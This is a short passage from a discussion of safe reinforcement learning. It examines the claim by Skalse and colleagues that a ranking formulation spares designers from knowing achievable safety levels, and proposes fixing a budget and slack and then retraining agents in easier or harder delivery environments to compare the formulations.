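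The main advantage that Skalse and colleagues claim for ranking is that the designer doesn't need to know how safe the agent can be. Giving both methods the same target removes that advantage. To test the claim, researchers could choose one budget and one slack in a first environment, then retrain both agents without changing either number in environments where safety is easier or harder to achieve, such as the delivery routes with better signals or during roadworks. If the agents had already learned equally well with the same target, any difference in the new environments could be attributed to the formulations.
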